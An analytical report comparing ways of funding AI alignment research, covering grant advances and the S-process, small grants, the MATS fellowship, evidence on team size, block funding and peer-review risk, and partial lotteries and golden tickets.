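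Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* compares the advances with the final recommendations. Wentworth had already received $200,000 when the evaluators recommended $258,000 for his research, leaving $58,000 to pay. James Payor, another researcher, had received $210,000 against an eventual recommendation of $202,000, and kept the difference. Across the round, grantors had paid $6.15 million of the $34.33 million in recommendations early, plus another $0.59 million above what the evaluators recommended, all of it to seven projects. The evaluators recommended some funding for all seven, so the $0.59 million presumably leaves out advances to projects they rejected entirely.

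### What the advances do to the grantor

A grantor who gets the money back can lend it again, which makes projects that are likely to be approved more attractive. Suppose a grantor has $100,000 and recovers each advance in full if the round funds the project, but loses it otherwise. The grantor can advance about $1 million over time by backing only projects with a 90% chance of approval, compared with $200,000 at a 50% chance and about $111,000 at 10%. Projects that the round will almost certainly approve therefore use up very little of the budget, while unusual projects use up much more.

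The Survival and Flourishing Fund adds a reward for good judgement. In its worked example, a grantor, Alice, starts with $200,000 and advances $50,000 to an institute, leaving $150,000. In the next round, evaluators value that $50,000 at $33,000, on a scale where the best dollar in the whole round is worth one dollar. Tallinn has set aside three times the total value of all the advances to replenish the grantors' budgets, so Alice gets $99,000 back, for a total of $249,000. If the evaluators had valued the advance at less than about $16,700, Alice would have ended up with less than the original $200,000.

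The evaluators settle Alice's account in the next round, usually long before anyone knows whether the research has worked. A grantor therefore loses when the evaluators dislike the choice, not when an experiment fails. This should make grantors fairly willing to fund risky projects whose promise others can see, and more hesitant about unfamiliar ones. The fund reduces this hesitation with a process that favours projects at least one evaluator is excited about over those that everyone finds acceptable. Lightcone Commons also encourages funders to partly repay grantors whose choices narrowly miss.

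The scheme could also encourage too much risk. A commenter on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement imagined a project that has a 10% chance of looking better than all the other advances combined but does more harm than good on average. If the evaluators can't assign it a negative value, a grantor who wants a bigger budget has a reason to back it. Little alignment research could do harm on that scale, so this is a stronger objection to using the scheme for, say, risky political campaigns than for individual stipends.

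Manifund's grantors have a similar freedom. *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000. Of the 146 grants made between April 2025 and June 2026, about half were for less than $7,000, and many paid for a conference trip or topped up somebody else's grant. But ten grants of $50,000 or more made up about two-fifths of the money, and most of those went to organisations. Marius Hobbhahn had wanted to support individuals studying whether AI systems secretly work against their developers, but gave $25,000, about half of the remaining budget, to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong. Grantors who are free to make small bets on unknown people may still not find enough of them to fund.

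### Small teams and disruptive papers

Small grants mostly pay for people working alone or in pairs, and there is a well-known finding that small teams do a different kind of science. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, studied more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. *Nature* published the final version in 2019. They used a disruption index, which compares the later papers that cite a given paper with those that cite its references:

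(A − B) / (A + B + C)

Here A is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and C the number that cite only the references. A score near 1 means that later papers nearly always cite the paper instead of its references, and a score near −1 means that they nearly always cite it together with them.

Wu and colleagues found that solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Solo authors also drew on older and less popular work. Some of this effect comes from differences in who works alone and what they work on, but nearly two-thirds of it remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same person in teams of different sizes and controlled for subject.

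The data are a poor fit for alignment research. The pattern didn't hold consistently in engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences, because the database covered only journals. It also doesn't cover web forums, where much independent alignment research appears. A bigger problem for anyone who wants to fund small teams is that they were no more disruptive than large ones among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from major government agencies. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may be conservative, that applicants may write what they think reviewers want, or that a funded plan may restrict researchers. They praise "bold, broke, solo investigators", which doesn't support giving them money. Supporters of small grants can plausibly answer that a one-day application with no fixed deliverables avoids most of these problems, but the study didn't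 look at grants of that kind.

Huang and Xie (2026) dispute this finding in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They argue that it mostly reflects the length of reference lists, because larger teams cite more papers. Suppose ten later papers cite a paper but none of its references, five cite both, and five cite only its references. Its disruption score is 5/20, or 0.25. If the same paper had a longer reference list, two of the ten might also cite one of the added references, and twenty more papers might cite only the references. The score would drop to 1/40, or 0.025, though the paper is no less original. When Huang and Xie deleted references at random until teams of every size had similar lists, disruption rose with team size. They also built a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. It identified prize-winning work better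 than the old index, and larger teams again scored higher.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. They object that most papers cite many obscure works, which later authors ignore, so the new index makes almost everything important look disruptive. In their example, a Nobel-winning experiment that reproduced an earlier discovery in a different gas scores −0.55 on the old index and +0.61 on the new one. This is a strong criticism of the new index, but it doesn't re-establish the old finding. Lin and colleagues show that, among papers with the same number of references, larger teams are more likely to produce work that strongly develops earlier ideas. They do not show that smaller teams are more likely to produce highly disruptive work, which is what a funder of individuals would want to know.

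In any case, the effect of team size is probably small. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, ran the analysis under many defensible combinations of choices. Larger teams consistently scored lower, but by so little that they question whether the difference matters in practice. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) instead reports that larger teams scored 0.09 standard deviations higher. The original study can mildly encourage a funder who already has good reasons to support individuals, but it isn't a sufficient reason on its own.

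### What a person can show in six months

The main objection to small grants follows from Manso's model. Unless renewal is very likely, a researcher on a six-month grant does better to stick to a known method, so a programme meant to encourage new ideas may end up paying for quick extensions of old ones.

Supporters reply that renewal can be easy, and Wentworth's history is the best evidence for this. EA Funds' *December 2021* lists another $50,000 for his research after his earlier LTFF grants, and by 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund was giving him six figures in general support, mostly in advance. But he had a reputation by then. A researcher without one can rely on easy renewal only if the funder says in advance what it will look for.

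Wentworth told a newcomer who planned to spend eight weeks trying alignment research before applying for a grant that writing up their process mattered more than writing up their results. A funder could apply the same test to renewals, asking what the researcher tried, why it failed and what they would do next, and renewing the grant if the answers were good. That would give a short grant much of the tolerance for failure that a long one offers, as long as the reviewers understood the work well enough to tell a good failure from a bad one.

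The other reply is that trying an idea costs little. A funder who would never pay someone for two years to pursue a strange idea might spend $25,000 on it, so more strange ideas get a first test, and the funder can then offer longer support to the people whose tests went well. This works for ideas that someone can test quickly, such as a new benchmark or an experiment on a small model. Another commenter on the eight-week plan thought it too short to achieve much, and suggested twelve to sixteen weeks. New ways of describing the alignment problem take much longer than that to prove useful, so a six-month grant suits them worst, even though Wentworth thinks they are the work best suited to independent researchers.

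## The case for fellowships and organisations

Supporters of fellowships doubt that a newcomer working alone can find a new way of describing the alignment problem. A stipend gives beginners time, but they may spend it on a question someone has already answered. They are also the least likely to notice when a method has failed, and in Manso's model exploring is worthwhile only for people who notice. On this view, newcomers lack mentors, colleagues, feedback and computing more than they lack money. A fellowship provides these for a few months, while an organisation keeps providing them and pays a salary that doesn't stop when one project fails.

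### What newcomers lack

Most of the evidence comes from MATS, the largest of the fellowships. At the start and end of its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked fellows what stood between them and a career in AI safety. Lack of mentorship and lack of collaborators were among the obstacles that shrank most over the ten weeks. Lack of funding became a bigger obstacle, and by the end only a thin publication record troubled more fellows. MATS was not surprised, since fellows who had just received a stipend had little reason to worry about money at the start. Newcomers seem to need mentors first, and then grants or jobs.

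Many fellows would also have come for less money. In a 2024 survey by MATS, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. The lowest stipend an earlier group would have accepted was $2,160 a month on average. MATS had cut its rate from $40 an hour to $30, or $4,800 a month, and could take about 18 more fellows as a result. These answers slightly understate how much the stipend matters, because the alumni already knew how useful the programme had been, some had savings or a job to go back to, and MATS had provided housing and food. They also leave out anyone who didn't take part because the stipend was too low.

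It is less clear that mentors are scarcer than money. In 2024 MATS still described mentors' time as its main constraint. But for winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be MATS mentors and wanted 223 fellows in total, while MATS had 80 places. For the following summer it chose 57 mentors from 115 applicants, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*. Not all the applicants would have been good mentors, and 95% of the winter 2023–24 mentors said that taking another fellow would slow their own projects. Still, more money would clearly have bought more mentoring, provided it went to a programme, because a lone researcher with a larger stipend can't easily buy an hour a week of a senior researcher's time.

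### How MATS works

MATS now runs three cohorts a year. According to MATS, fellows in the winter 2027 cohort, which starts in January, will get $6,400 a month for twelve weeks, plus housing, meals and travel. Those on technical tracks can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing, and the others up to $8,000. The technical allowance totals roughly $43,000 over the programme, about the same as the LTFF's average grant.

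Applicants first choose broad research areas, called tracks, and then apply to streams, each led by one or more mentors with a research agenda. Mentors rank the applicants, applicants rank the streams, and MATS uses both rankings to make offers. For summer 2026, 2,203 people applied and 126 received offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* MATS (2026) found that applications explain at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows.

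Mentors meet their fellows for at least an hour a week. A research manager employed by MATS also checks in weekly to find out what is holding the project up. In winter 2023–24, the median fellow estimated that these check-ins had raised their output by 10%, and would have given them up for a grant of $1,000. One of those fellows, however, said their research would have been far less valuable without the mentor's advice on which directions to pursue.

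At the end of the programme, fellows can apply for a 6- to 12-month extension, which now pays $7,680 a month and includes continued mentoring and computing resources. More than 80% of applicants get it. A fellow can therefore have nearly 15 months of almost continuous support, longer than most LTFF stipends.

In spring 2024, MATS extension fellows usually had to find their own money, and 42 of them applied to the LTFF. The fund accepted 30 (71%), compared with about 19% of all applicants at the time. Mentors and MATS had already screened these people, which accounts for some of the gap. MATS had also designed its mid-programme assignment around the LTFF's application form, and one of the fund's grantmakers ran a workshop on how it made decisions. MATS now pays for extensions itself, which makes it a substantial funder of independent research.

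### Who chooses the first project

A fellow who chooses a stream has chosen a general subject, and how much freedom remains depends on the mentor. In MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks write, "We will assign the project direction", and leave the tactics to the fellow. A biosecurity mentor offers "wide latitude", including for ideas the mentor hasn't considered. Most arrangements fall between the two. For example, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that works on mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, chooses a project with each fellow based on its research goals and the fellow's preferences.

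In the stream run by Anthropic researchers, fellows hear project pitches and can pitch their own. They get about a week to try some out, and then MATS assigns them to projects. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere pitching projects for the summer cohort. Whoever pitched a project leads it. A fellow's first project is therefore usually someone else's idea, though the fellow had some say in choosing it.

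Fellowships can help exploratory work, because senior researchers often have untried ideas and no time to test them. One MATS mentor said the biggest result of mentoring there was "the whole line of steering vectors", a technique for changing a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its internal signals. Another said a project on benchmarks for interpretability, the study of how trained models work inside, would not have happened otherwise.

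Conference deadlines discourage exploration, however. The spring 2024 extension began on 1 April, and the deadline for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, was 22 May. MATS reports that such deadlines shaped what fellows worked on, and it planned to tie projects more closely to these deadlines. Fellows valued the extension for the chance to finish papers, and most welcomed the move from exploring to carrying out a plan.

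MATS was also pleased that fewer participants were worried about their publication record at the end of the winter 2023–24 programme than at the start. It thought they had concentrated on publishable projects "instead of pivoting repeatedly". That approach is sensible for someone who needs a job within the year, but a researcher who tries an unproven method, sees it fail and tries another will also seem to be pivoting repeatedly.

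### What became of the fellows

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It got 72 replies, a 46% response rate. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (limiting the harm a misaligned model could do), and another 29% were doing independent alignment research. Some 68% had published alignment research, most often as a LessWrong post, and 63% had met a research collaborator through the programme. The other fellows were a significant part of the programme's value, or the most valuable part, according to 82% of respondents, while 72% said this of mentorship.

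More than half of the alumni didn't reply. The share of alumni who were independent researchers would be about 13% if none of the people who didn't reply were, and about 68% if all of them were, though both extremes are unlikely. MATS says that 75% of alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security, which is close to the 78% in the survey who were doing alignment work of either kind. That is mildly reassuring about the people who didn't reply, although the newer figure covers many more cohorts and a broader field.

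MATS reports that about 75% of fellows in its spring 2024 extension produced some public output, such as a paper, a forum post or a codebase. Only 18 of the 36 fellows answered a follow-up about five months after the extension ended. Of those 18, six (33%) were doing independent research, four (22%) were doing a PhD and three (17%) had no paid work.

Some of the report's other numbers are doubtful because its summary and main text don't match. In the summary, 6% of fellows were at technical safety organisations, while in the main text about 17% were at established organisations. According to the summary, conferences accepted 57% of the published work, but according to the main text, 57% of all fellows had a peer-reviewed paper. If the summary is right, only about 43% of fellows had one.

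The largest survey, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies from alumni of cohorts since the first. MATS gives no response rate and warns that the replies lean heavily towards engaged and successful alumni. It asked how the programme had helped:

| Benefit | Alumni who named it |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional contacts | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
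| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |

Alumni named skill most often, 32 times, although the commentary beside this table puts contacts and the CV first. The commentary still has a point, because alumni named contacts, CVs and references 75 times in total, and all three help a person get chosen. If fellowships mainly make people easier to recognise as good, they help the individual but may not change the research very much.

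None of these surveys has a comparison group, so they can't show what the fellows would have done otherwise. At the start of the winter 2023–24 programme, 24% of fellows said they would probably have spent the winter doing independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said they would probably have done so with one. MATS also chooses people who are likely to succeed anyway. In the 2024 survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but that figure combines two different answers, and the respondents had reason to feel grateful. The surveys also count jobs and papers without recording whether the research was exploratory, so a programme that turned adventurous people into reliable producers of incremental papers would score well.

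### Do fellowships narrow the field?

One alumnus said the most valuable part of MATS was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". Wentworth, who wants newcomers to bring their own descriptions, would see a danger in that. If most newcomers pass through one programme, its mentors' interests could become the interests of the whole field.

The usual evidence for this worry is the winter 2023–24 cohort, in which 52% of the final presentations were on interpretability, including 37% on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the steps a network computes. MATS estimated that the field had about 500 technical researchers at the time, so its intake of about 60 was large enough to shift the field's direction unintentionally. The cohort may not be typical, though, since MATS called it the "most empirical research dominated cohort" it had run.

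MATS decided that mechanistic interpretability had too large a share and set out to reduce it. The next cohort, in summer 2024, was about 50% larger and, according to MATS, had at least four mentors in AI governance. For winter 2024–25, MATS accepted a relatively low proportion of the interpretability researchers who applied to mentor, and a relatively high proportion of those who worked on testing or overseeing models. It accepted mentors whom its advisers rated at least 7 out of 10, and some rated between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied. The LTFF was also raising its bar for interpretability in 2024, so two of the main routes into the field were pushing people away from the subject at about the same time. Deliberate corrections like these can also narrow the field if everyone makes them at once.

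The summer 2026 figures allow a rough test of whether selection favours some subjects. Applicants could tick several tracks, so the shares add up to more than 100%, and the shares reflect applicants' interests rather than their final projects.

| Track | Share of 2,203 applicants | Share of 126 offers |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 76% | 85% |
| Theory | 31% | 29% |
| Technical governance | 17% | 16% |
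| Policy and strategy | 20% | 13% |
| Computing infrastructure | 13% | 5% |

Selection shifted the mix only moderately towards empirical work, and theory kept its share. People interested in theory still made up nearly a third of applicants. The summer programme included ARC's stream and one on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of when people could justifiably trust an AI system. The autumn programme added tracks on biosecurity and on founding organisations.

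Fellowships don't seem to crowd out whole subjects. Narrowing within a subject is harder to rule out, because the median fellow in winter 2024–25 shared a mentor with two others, and nobody has measured how far fellows later depart from their mentors' agendas. The large minority who go on to independent work at least have the chance to do so.

### Steady and competitive money in Japan

Organisations could also protect new ideas by giving people money they don't have to compete for. Japanese universities offered a good test because many professors there used both competitive and non-competitive funding. *Funding model and creativity in science* (Wang, Lee and Walsh, 2018) compared papers funded by competitive project grants with papers funded by block funding, which a university passes on to its researchers without judging their proposals. At national universities, the block funding was roughly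 $25,000 a year for each professor's unit.

Wang and colleagues sampled papers published between 2001 and 2006 and asked one author of each where the project's money had come from. They wrote to 7,652 authors and got 2,081 replies (27%), 1,399 of them from professors at universities or hospitals. They counted a project as competitively funded if at least a quarter of its money came from outside the institution, and about three-quarters of the projects met that threshold.

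To measure novelty they looked at which journals a paper cited together. For each pair of journals, they divided the number of times that papers cited the two together in a given year by the number expected from chance:

commonness = (observed pairs × all pairs) / (pairs with journal A × pairs with journal B)

Suppose a year has 10 million journal pairs, with journal A in 10,000 of them and journal B in 20,000. By chance, we would expect A and B to be paired 20 times. If they were paired only twice, their commonness is 2/20, or 0.1, and a paper that cites both is making an unusual combination. Wang and colleagues scored each paper by the negative logarithm of a commonness value near the rarest end of its list of pairs, so a higher score means a more novel paper.

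They had expected competitive funding to produce more conventional work, but competitively funded papers scored 0.35 higher for novelty on average, about a sixth of a standard deviation. The difference varied widely between researchers. The table gives the estimated gap in novelty between competitive and block funding for each group, with negative numbers meaning that block-funded papers were more novel.

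| Author of the paper | Competitive minus block |
|---|---|
| Associate or full professor | +0.60 |
| Assistant professor | −0.34 |
| Man | +0.40 |
| Woman | −0.55 |
| At one of the seven leading national universities | +0.89 |
| Elsewhere | +0.25 |

The differences by rank and by sex were statistically significant, but the difference by university was not. Women wrote only 5% of the papers, and the result for women weakened when Wang and colleagues defined competitive funding in other ways. The result for junior researchers is firmer. Assistant professors' papers were more novel than their senior colleagues' by 0.71 under block funding but less novel by 0.23 under competitive funding.

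Wang and colleagues suspect two causes. Reviewers may trust an odd idea from a professor but not from a beginner, and beginners may become more cautious once they have promised a funder a particular result. To separate the two, they compared projects that had gone to plan with projects that had changed course, reasoning that a grant could have altered only the second kind. The disadvantage of junior researchers on competitive funding was 0.79 in the projects that went to plan and 2.06 in those that changed, which suggests that both causes are at work. They admit that the test relies on "perhaps heroic assumptions". They also had no data on rejected proposals, so junior researchers may have sent funders their safer ideas.

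Other work suggests the opposite for young researchers. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) summarises a study of European Research Council grants, which found that early-career winners were more likely to do risky research than rejected applicants, while established winners were not. But applicants with a record of risky work were less likely to win. Competitive funding may therefore free young scientists who win it to take risks, while discouraging others from proposing anything unusual.

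The Japanese results are relevant to alignment because most independent researchers are in a similar position to the assistant professors, or a more junior one. They have short records and compete for money repeatedly. The block money usually went to a unit headed by a full professor, yet junior members still did their most novel work on it, which is some evidence that working under a senior researcher need not stifle new ideas. But most of the assistant professors had permanent jobs, and the block money came on top of a salary. An alignment organisation that hires people for a year at a time and assigns their projects would give them neither a permanent job nor block money on top of their salary. Wang and colleagues also sampled published papers, so their results leave out any novel projects that failed completely.

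### What organisations can carry

An organisation can also spread the risk of failure. In the earlier example, a lone researcher who tried the new method would have nothing to show 60% of the time. An organisation with ten such projects, each succeeding or failing independently, would have nothing to show less than 1% of the time and at least three successes about 83% of the time. Its director could keep paying the people whose projects had failed and still write a strong application for renewal.

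Projects within one organisation may not fail independently. Ten projects that rely on one view of alignment will mostly fail together if that view is wrong. An organisation protects its staff well from a failed experiment but much less well from a mistaken agenda, and its director may be the last to admit the mistake. Some fellows in the spring 2024 extension worried that organisations wouldn't give them enough flexibility over their research direction. MATS spreads its risk more widely because its mentors disagree with one another, and it describes its choice of mentors as a "diverse portfolio of research bets".

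Organisations can also use far more money than individuals can. Resolution's award alone would have paid for about 3,700 grants of the LTFF's average size, and no small team of grantmakers could assess that many applications well.

However, there are too few organisations to employ everyone who wants to join one. At the end of MATS's spring 2024 extension, sixteen fellows described their plans. Almost all hoped to join an existing organisation, as a first or second choice, and MATS acknowledged that this conflicted with the small number of openings. It found no clear case of anyone who planned to join a leading AI company and then did so. Funding more individuals would not create these jobs, which is the main reason to fund new organisations. MATS opened its track for founders in autumn 2026 and credits its alumni with more than thirty initiatives already.

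Some of the MATS alumni's organisations work on unusual ideas. MATS lists Apollo Research, Timaeus, Simplex and Leap Labs, whose first year the LTFF had funded. One alumnus said that Apollo would not exist without the programme. ARC, an older organisation, was still taking fellows for theoretical work in 2026, although most newcomers to the field want to run experiments. These examples show that organisations can sustain unusual work, but not how often they do, because the examples leave out any that closed or switched to less risky projects.

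Organisations also need renewals. The awards to Redwood Research and Epoch AI last much longer than a typical stipend, but a theoretical agenda may need ten years. Its director will face the same decision as a researcher in month five of a six-month grant, with other people's salaries depending on it.

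## The case for lotteries and other ways of choosing

Long grants, small grants, fellowships and organisations all depend on somebody choosing who gets the money. Some critics think this choice discourages new ideas more than the terms of the grant do. They believe reviewers reject risky proposals, so generous terms go to people who weren't planning anything unusual. They also believe reviewers can't reliably rank good proposals, so much of the effort spent ranking them is wasted.

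These complaints call for different remedies. Drawing lots among good proposals makes sense if reviewers are bad at ranking them, but it doesn't help an idea that reviewers have already rejected as too strange.

### Do reviewers turn away risky work?

The best evidence on risk comes from renewals of the NIH's R01 grants. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) studied 103,164 funding periods of these grants between 1980 and 2015, 45% of which the NIH renewed.

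They judged how risky the work had been from the papers it produced, using four measures: the citation gap between a grant's most and least cited papers, how disruptive its most disruptive paper was, how far the scientist had moved from the topics of the previous five years, and how much the work differed from that of other scientists funded through the same review committee. The table shows how many percentage points the renewal rates of the safest and riskiest tenths of grants were above or below the rate for grants in the middle.

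| Measure of risk | Safest tenth | Riskiest tenth | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between most and least cited papers | +5.1 | −4.4 | 9.5 |
| Most disruptive paper | +8.9 | −2.2 | 11.1 |
| Distance from the scientist's earlier topics | +4.1 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
| Distance from colleagues' topics | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |

The gaps are between 9.5% and 24.4% of the renewal rate for grants in the middle. On every measure, the safest grants gained more than the riskiest lost. The difference is clearest for disruption, where the riskiest tenth did only slightly worse than ordinary grants. Reviewers seem to have rewarded caution more than they punished risk, but either way scientists have the same reason to choose safe projects.

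Novelty raised the chance of renewal by about as much as risk lowered it. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted work as novel if it combined keywords that had first appeared together in the biomedical literature within the past three years. Proposals that may not work are at a disadvantage, but reviewers do not seem to dislike new ideas as such, so a cheap test of a new question, like Joshua Clymer's benchmark, would probably do well with them.

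On most of the measures, the penalty for risk was larger for scientists on their first R01 or within ten years of finishing their training. It was smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences, although there were too few of them for a precise estimate. Azoulay and Greenblatt think newcomers should face the smaller penalty, because a funder knows least about them and so has the most to learn from letting them try something uncertain. They also found that, among grants the NIH renewed, the riskier ones usually led to papers that more patents cited. This suggests that risky work had to be better than safe work to be renewed. The patent result reversed for one of the four measures when they allowed for how productive the first grant had been.

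The study is observational, and Azoulay and Greenblatt describe their results as correlations, although they compared scientists of similar age, funding history and citation record. Scientists who changed topic may have done so because the original project was going badly. Some may never have applied for renewal, and the data do not separate them from those the NIH rejected. Azoulay and Greenblatt also inferred the risk of the next project from the papers of the last one, and left out grants that produced no papers, which are the clearest failures. They suspect that the true penalty is larger, because the riskiest applicants never won a first grant and so do not appear in the data. That is plausible, but confirming it would require the NIH's rejected applications.

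One of their checks is particularly relevant to long grants. Scientists who had proposed moving to a new topic in their original application, and whom the NIH had funded to do so, lost about as much at renewal as those who changed topic without proposing it. A funder can therefore choose an adventurous project and still penalise it later, unless the funder also changes how it decides on renewals.

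### Averages and disagreement

The way a panel combines its members' scores could explain some of this caution. The NIH averages the scores and funds proposals in order until the money runs out. A proposal that gets 9 out of 9 from one reviewer and 4 from each of the other four averages 5, so it ranks below one that all five reviewers give a 6, even though nobody is excited about the second.

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, tested whether scientists would choose in the same way. They showed 313 biomedical researchers the titles of real NIH projects, with abstracts available, and attached invented scores from a panel of 30. Each researcher ranked four projects at a time. Because the scores were random, the rankings showed how much weight the researchers gave to the average score and to the spread.

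The researchers slightly preferred projects that reviewers disagreed about. Raising a project's average score by one standard deviation increased its chance of selection by 18 percentage points, from a baseline of 33%. Raising the variance of its scores by one standard deviation, with the average unchanged, increased that chance by 1.8 points. Researchers whose own work was closest to a project were the most tolerant of disagreement about it, which is reassuring because earlier studies had found that experts judge proposals in their own field more harshly. The researchers did not weigh bad reviews more heavily than good ones.

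Tight budgets weakened this tolerance. A separate group of 250 researchers each chose four projects out of ten, then had to drop one because the budget had shrunk. They tended to drop projects that had divided the panel. When the budget grew instead, they did not favor divisive projects in choosing what to add. If alignment funders behave similarly, the LTFF's shortage of money in 2023 may have led it to choose more cautiously as well as to fund fewer projects.

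The money in this experiment was imaginary, and only 9% of the scientists contacted finished it. Carson and colleagues estimate that following the preferences of the closest experts would reverse about one funding decision in ten. The experiment shows that scientists would accept more disagreement than the NIH's rule does, but it didn't test whether divisive projects turn out better.

### How finely can reviewers rank?

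*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reviews earlier evidence on how much luck affects grant rankings. For one Australian competition, researchers simulated the results with different reviewers. Of the 620 grants that had won funding, 59% lost in some of the simulations, and only 9% of all 2,705 applications won in every one. Another study covered 6,873 American heart and lung grants, some of which later produced a paper in the top tenth by citations. When one of these was compared with a grant that had not produced such a paper, reviewers had ranked the more successful grant higher 52% of the time, while chance would give 50%. All of these grants had won funding, so reviewers would probably have done better at separating good applications from poor ones.

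In alignment, MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares what the fellowship knew about fellows when they applied with the ratings their mentors later gave them. On a scale from 0 (applications did not help predict the ratings) to 1 (applications predicted them perfectly), three successive cohorts scored 0.08, 0.34 and 0.26. Two of these scores are above the maximum that MATS gives, which is about a quarter.

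Each figure is based on 55 to 67 fellows, and a model with several inputs will fit some of the noise in a group that small, so the true figures may be lower. But mentors could rate only the people MATS had admitted. Applications would probably have predicted ratings a good deal better if MATS had also admitted a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise have rejected.

A timed coding test gave the strangest result. Applicants who did well on it were considerably more likely to get in, but in three cohorts their scores had almost no relationship with their mentors' ratings. Reviewers who read the applications did better. Their four scores, for independence, publications, technical skill and motivation, together predicted 16% of the variation in one cohort and 18% in another, according to MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*

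The ratings are an imperfect target. Mentors scored four qualities, but the scores were so closely correlated that mentors seem mostly to have recorded a general impression. A fellow's performance also depends on the project and on getting along with the mentor, which no application can reveal. MATS concludes that it can at best spot applicants who are unlikely to succeed, and that ranking people within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". Supporters of lotteries would draw lots in this situation. MATS did not propose a lottery, and instead recommended giving the coding test less weight and setting a firm minimum score.

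Judging proposals seems to be about as hard as judging people. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had an AI model write AI safety research proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them. Four researchers scored the same proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of a researcher in the other pair an estimated 53% of the time. After the discussion, the figure was 68%, counting only judgements that researchers were strongly confident in.

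Baig and colleagues then kept only the clearest cases, in which the two proposals differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. They estimate that researchers agree 77% of the time on the remaining 92 comparisons. The best AI model they tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points, and most models were close to chance. Because the 77% covers only the easy comparisons, the 53% is nearer to what a funder gets when several people each read a stack of applications alone.

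The discussions also showed that some people had disagreed about whether a technique would work, while others had simply misread the proposal. A short conversation can correct a misreading, so funders can improve their choices more easily by having reviewers discuss proposals than by replacing the reviewers. Agreement is a weak standard, though, because all the researchers could be wrong about what will matter in five years.

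The results also suggest a limit on using AI to sift applications. For its summer 2026 programme, MATS used language models to screen applicants and score the materials of those who passed. On the main empirical track, the 600 or so applicants with the highest scores went on to the mentors. The models did badly on a test that resembles choosing between two good applications, which is a different task from screening out clearly weak ones.

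### Lotteries, golden tickets and splitting the bill

In a partial lottery, reviewers decide which proposals are good enough to fund, and the funder draws some or all of the winners from those at random. Suppose a funder can afford 20 of 100 proposals. Reviewers reject the 60 they consider too weak and approve the 10 they agree are outstanding. The funder then draws 10 of the remaining 30, so each of these has a one-in-three chance. Under an ordinary ranking, the proposal in 15th place would be funded and the one in 25th rejected, although a different panel might easily have swapped them.

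The draw could also change what people propose. Someone whose proposal is already above the threshold gains less by making it look safer, unless that would lift it into the outstanding group. But reviewers still decide which proposals enter the draw, and they can exclude any they consider implausible.

A golden ticket deals with that problem by allowing one reviewer to fund a proposal that the others would reject. Each reviewer gets only one, which is meant to make them save it for a proposal they strongly believe in. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given golden tickets to reviewers in one of its programmes since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation proposed trials in its budget request for 2027. Wang found that 53 of 239 rejected proposals in a Swiss competition had at least one reviewer who had voted above the funding line, so there would have been many candidates for a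 golden ticket.

The S-process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to distribute money and Lightcone Commons uses a version of, is more elaborate. Neither version needs the evaluators to agree. Each evaluator ranks projects and says how much money each should get before the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. Funders can rank projects too, or they can rank evaluators, for example by following one person's recommendations until another's are better. Software calculates where everyone's money would go. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, its evaluators then discuss their assessments, vote on which ones to discuss next, and revise their rankings until the last meeting ends.

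When two funders want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one has $3 million to give away and the other has $1 million. The larger funder wants to give a project up to $100,000, and the smaller one thinks it should get $150,000.

| Part of the grant | Larger funder pays | Smaller funder pays |
|---|---|---|
| First $100,000, which both want to fund | $75,000 | $25,000 |
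| Next $50,000, which only the smaller funder wants to fund | Nothing | $50,000 |
| Total | $75,000 | $75,000 |

The project gets the full $150,000 that its keenest supporter thinks it should have. The smaller funder pays half of what it would have paid alone and can spend the rest on the next project on its list. A committee that averaged the two opinions would have awarded $125,000, and one that required both funders to approve every dollar would have awarded $100,000.

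The same logic protects unusual projects. A proposal that nine evaluators think is mediocre and one thinks is excellent still gets money if some funder goes far enough down the tenth evaluator's list. No participant can block another's grant. In effect, each evaluator has a golden ticket whose size depends on how much funders trust them.

Lightcone Commons has also tried to make applying less work. It imported recent applications from the LTFF, Manifund and Grantmaking.ai, so that a researcher who had applied to one of these could reach several funders at once. Evaluators don't have to look at every application, which leaves them more time for the ones they consider but makes it easier to overlook unknown researchers.

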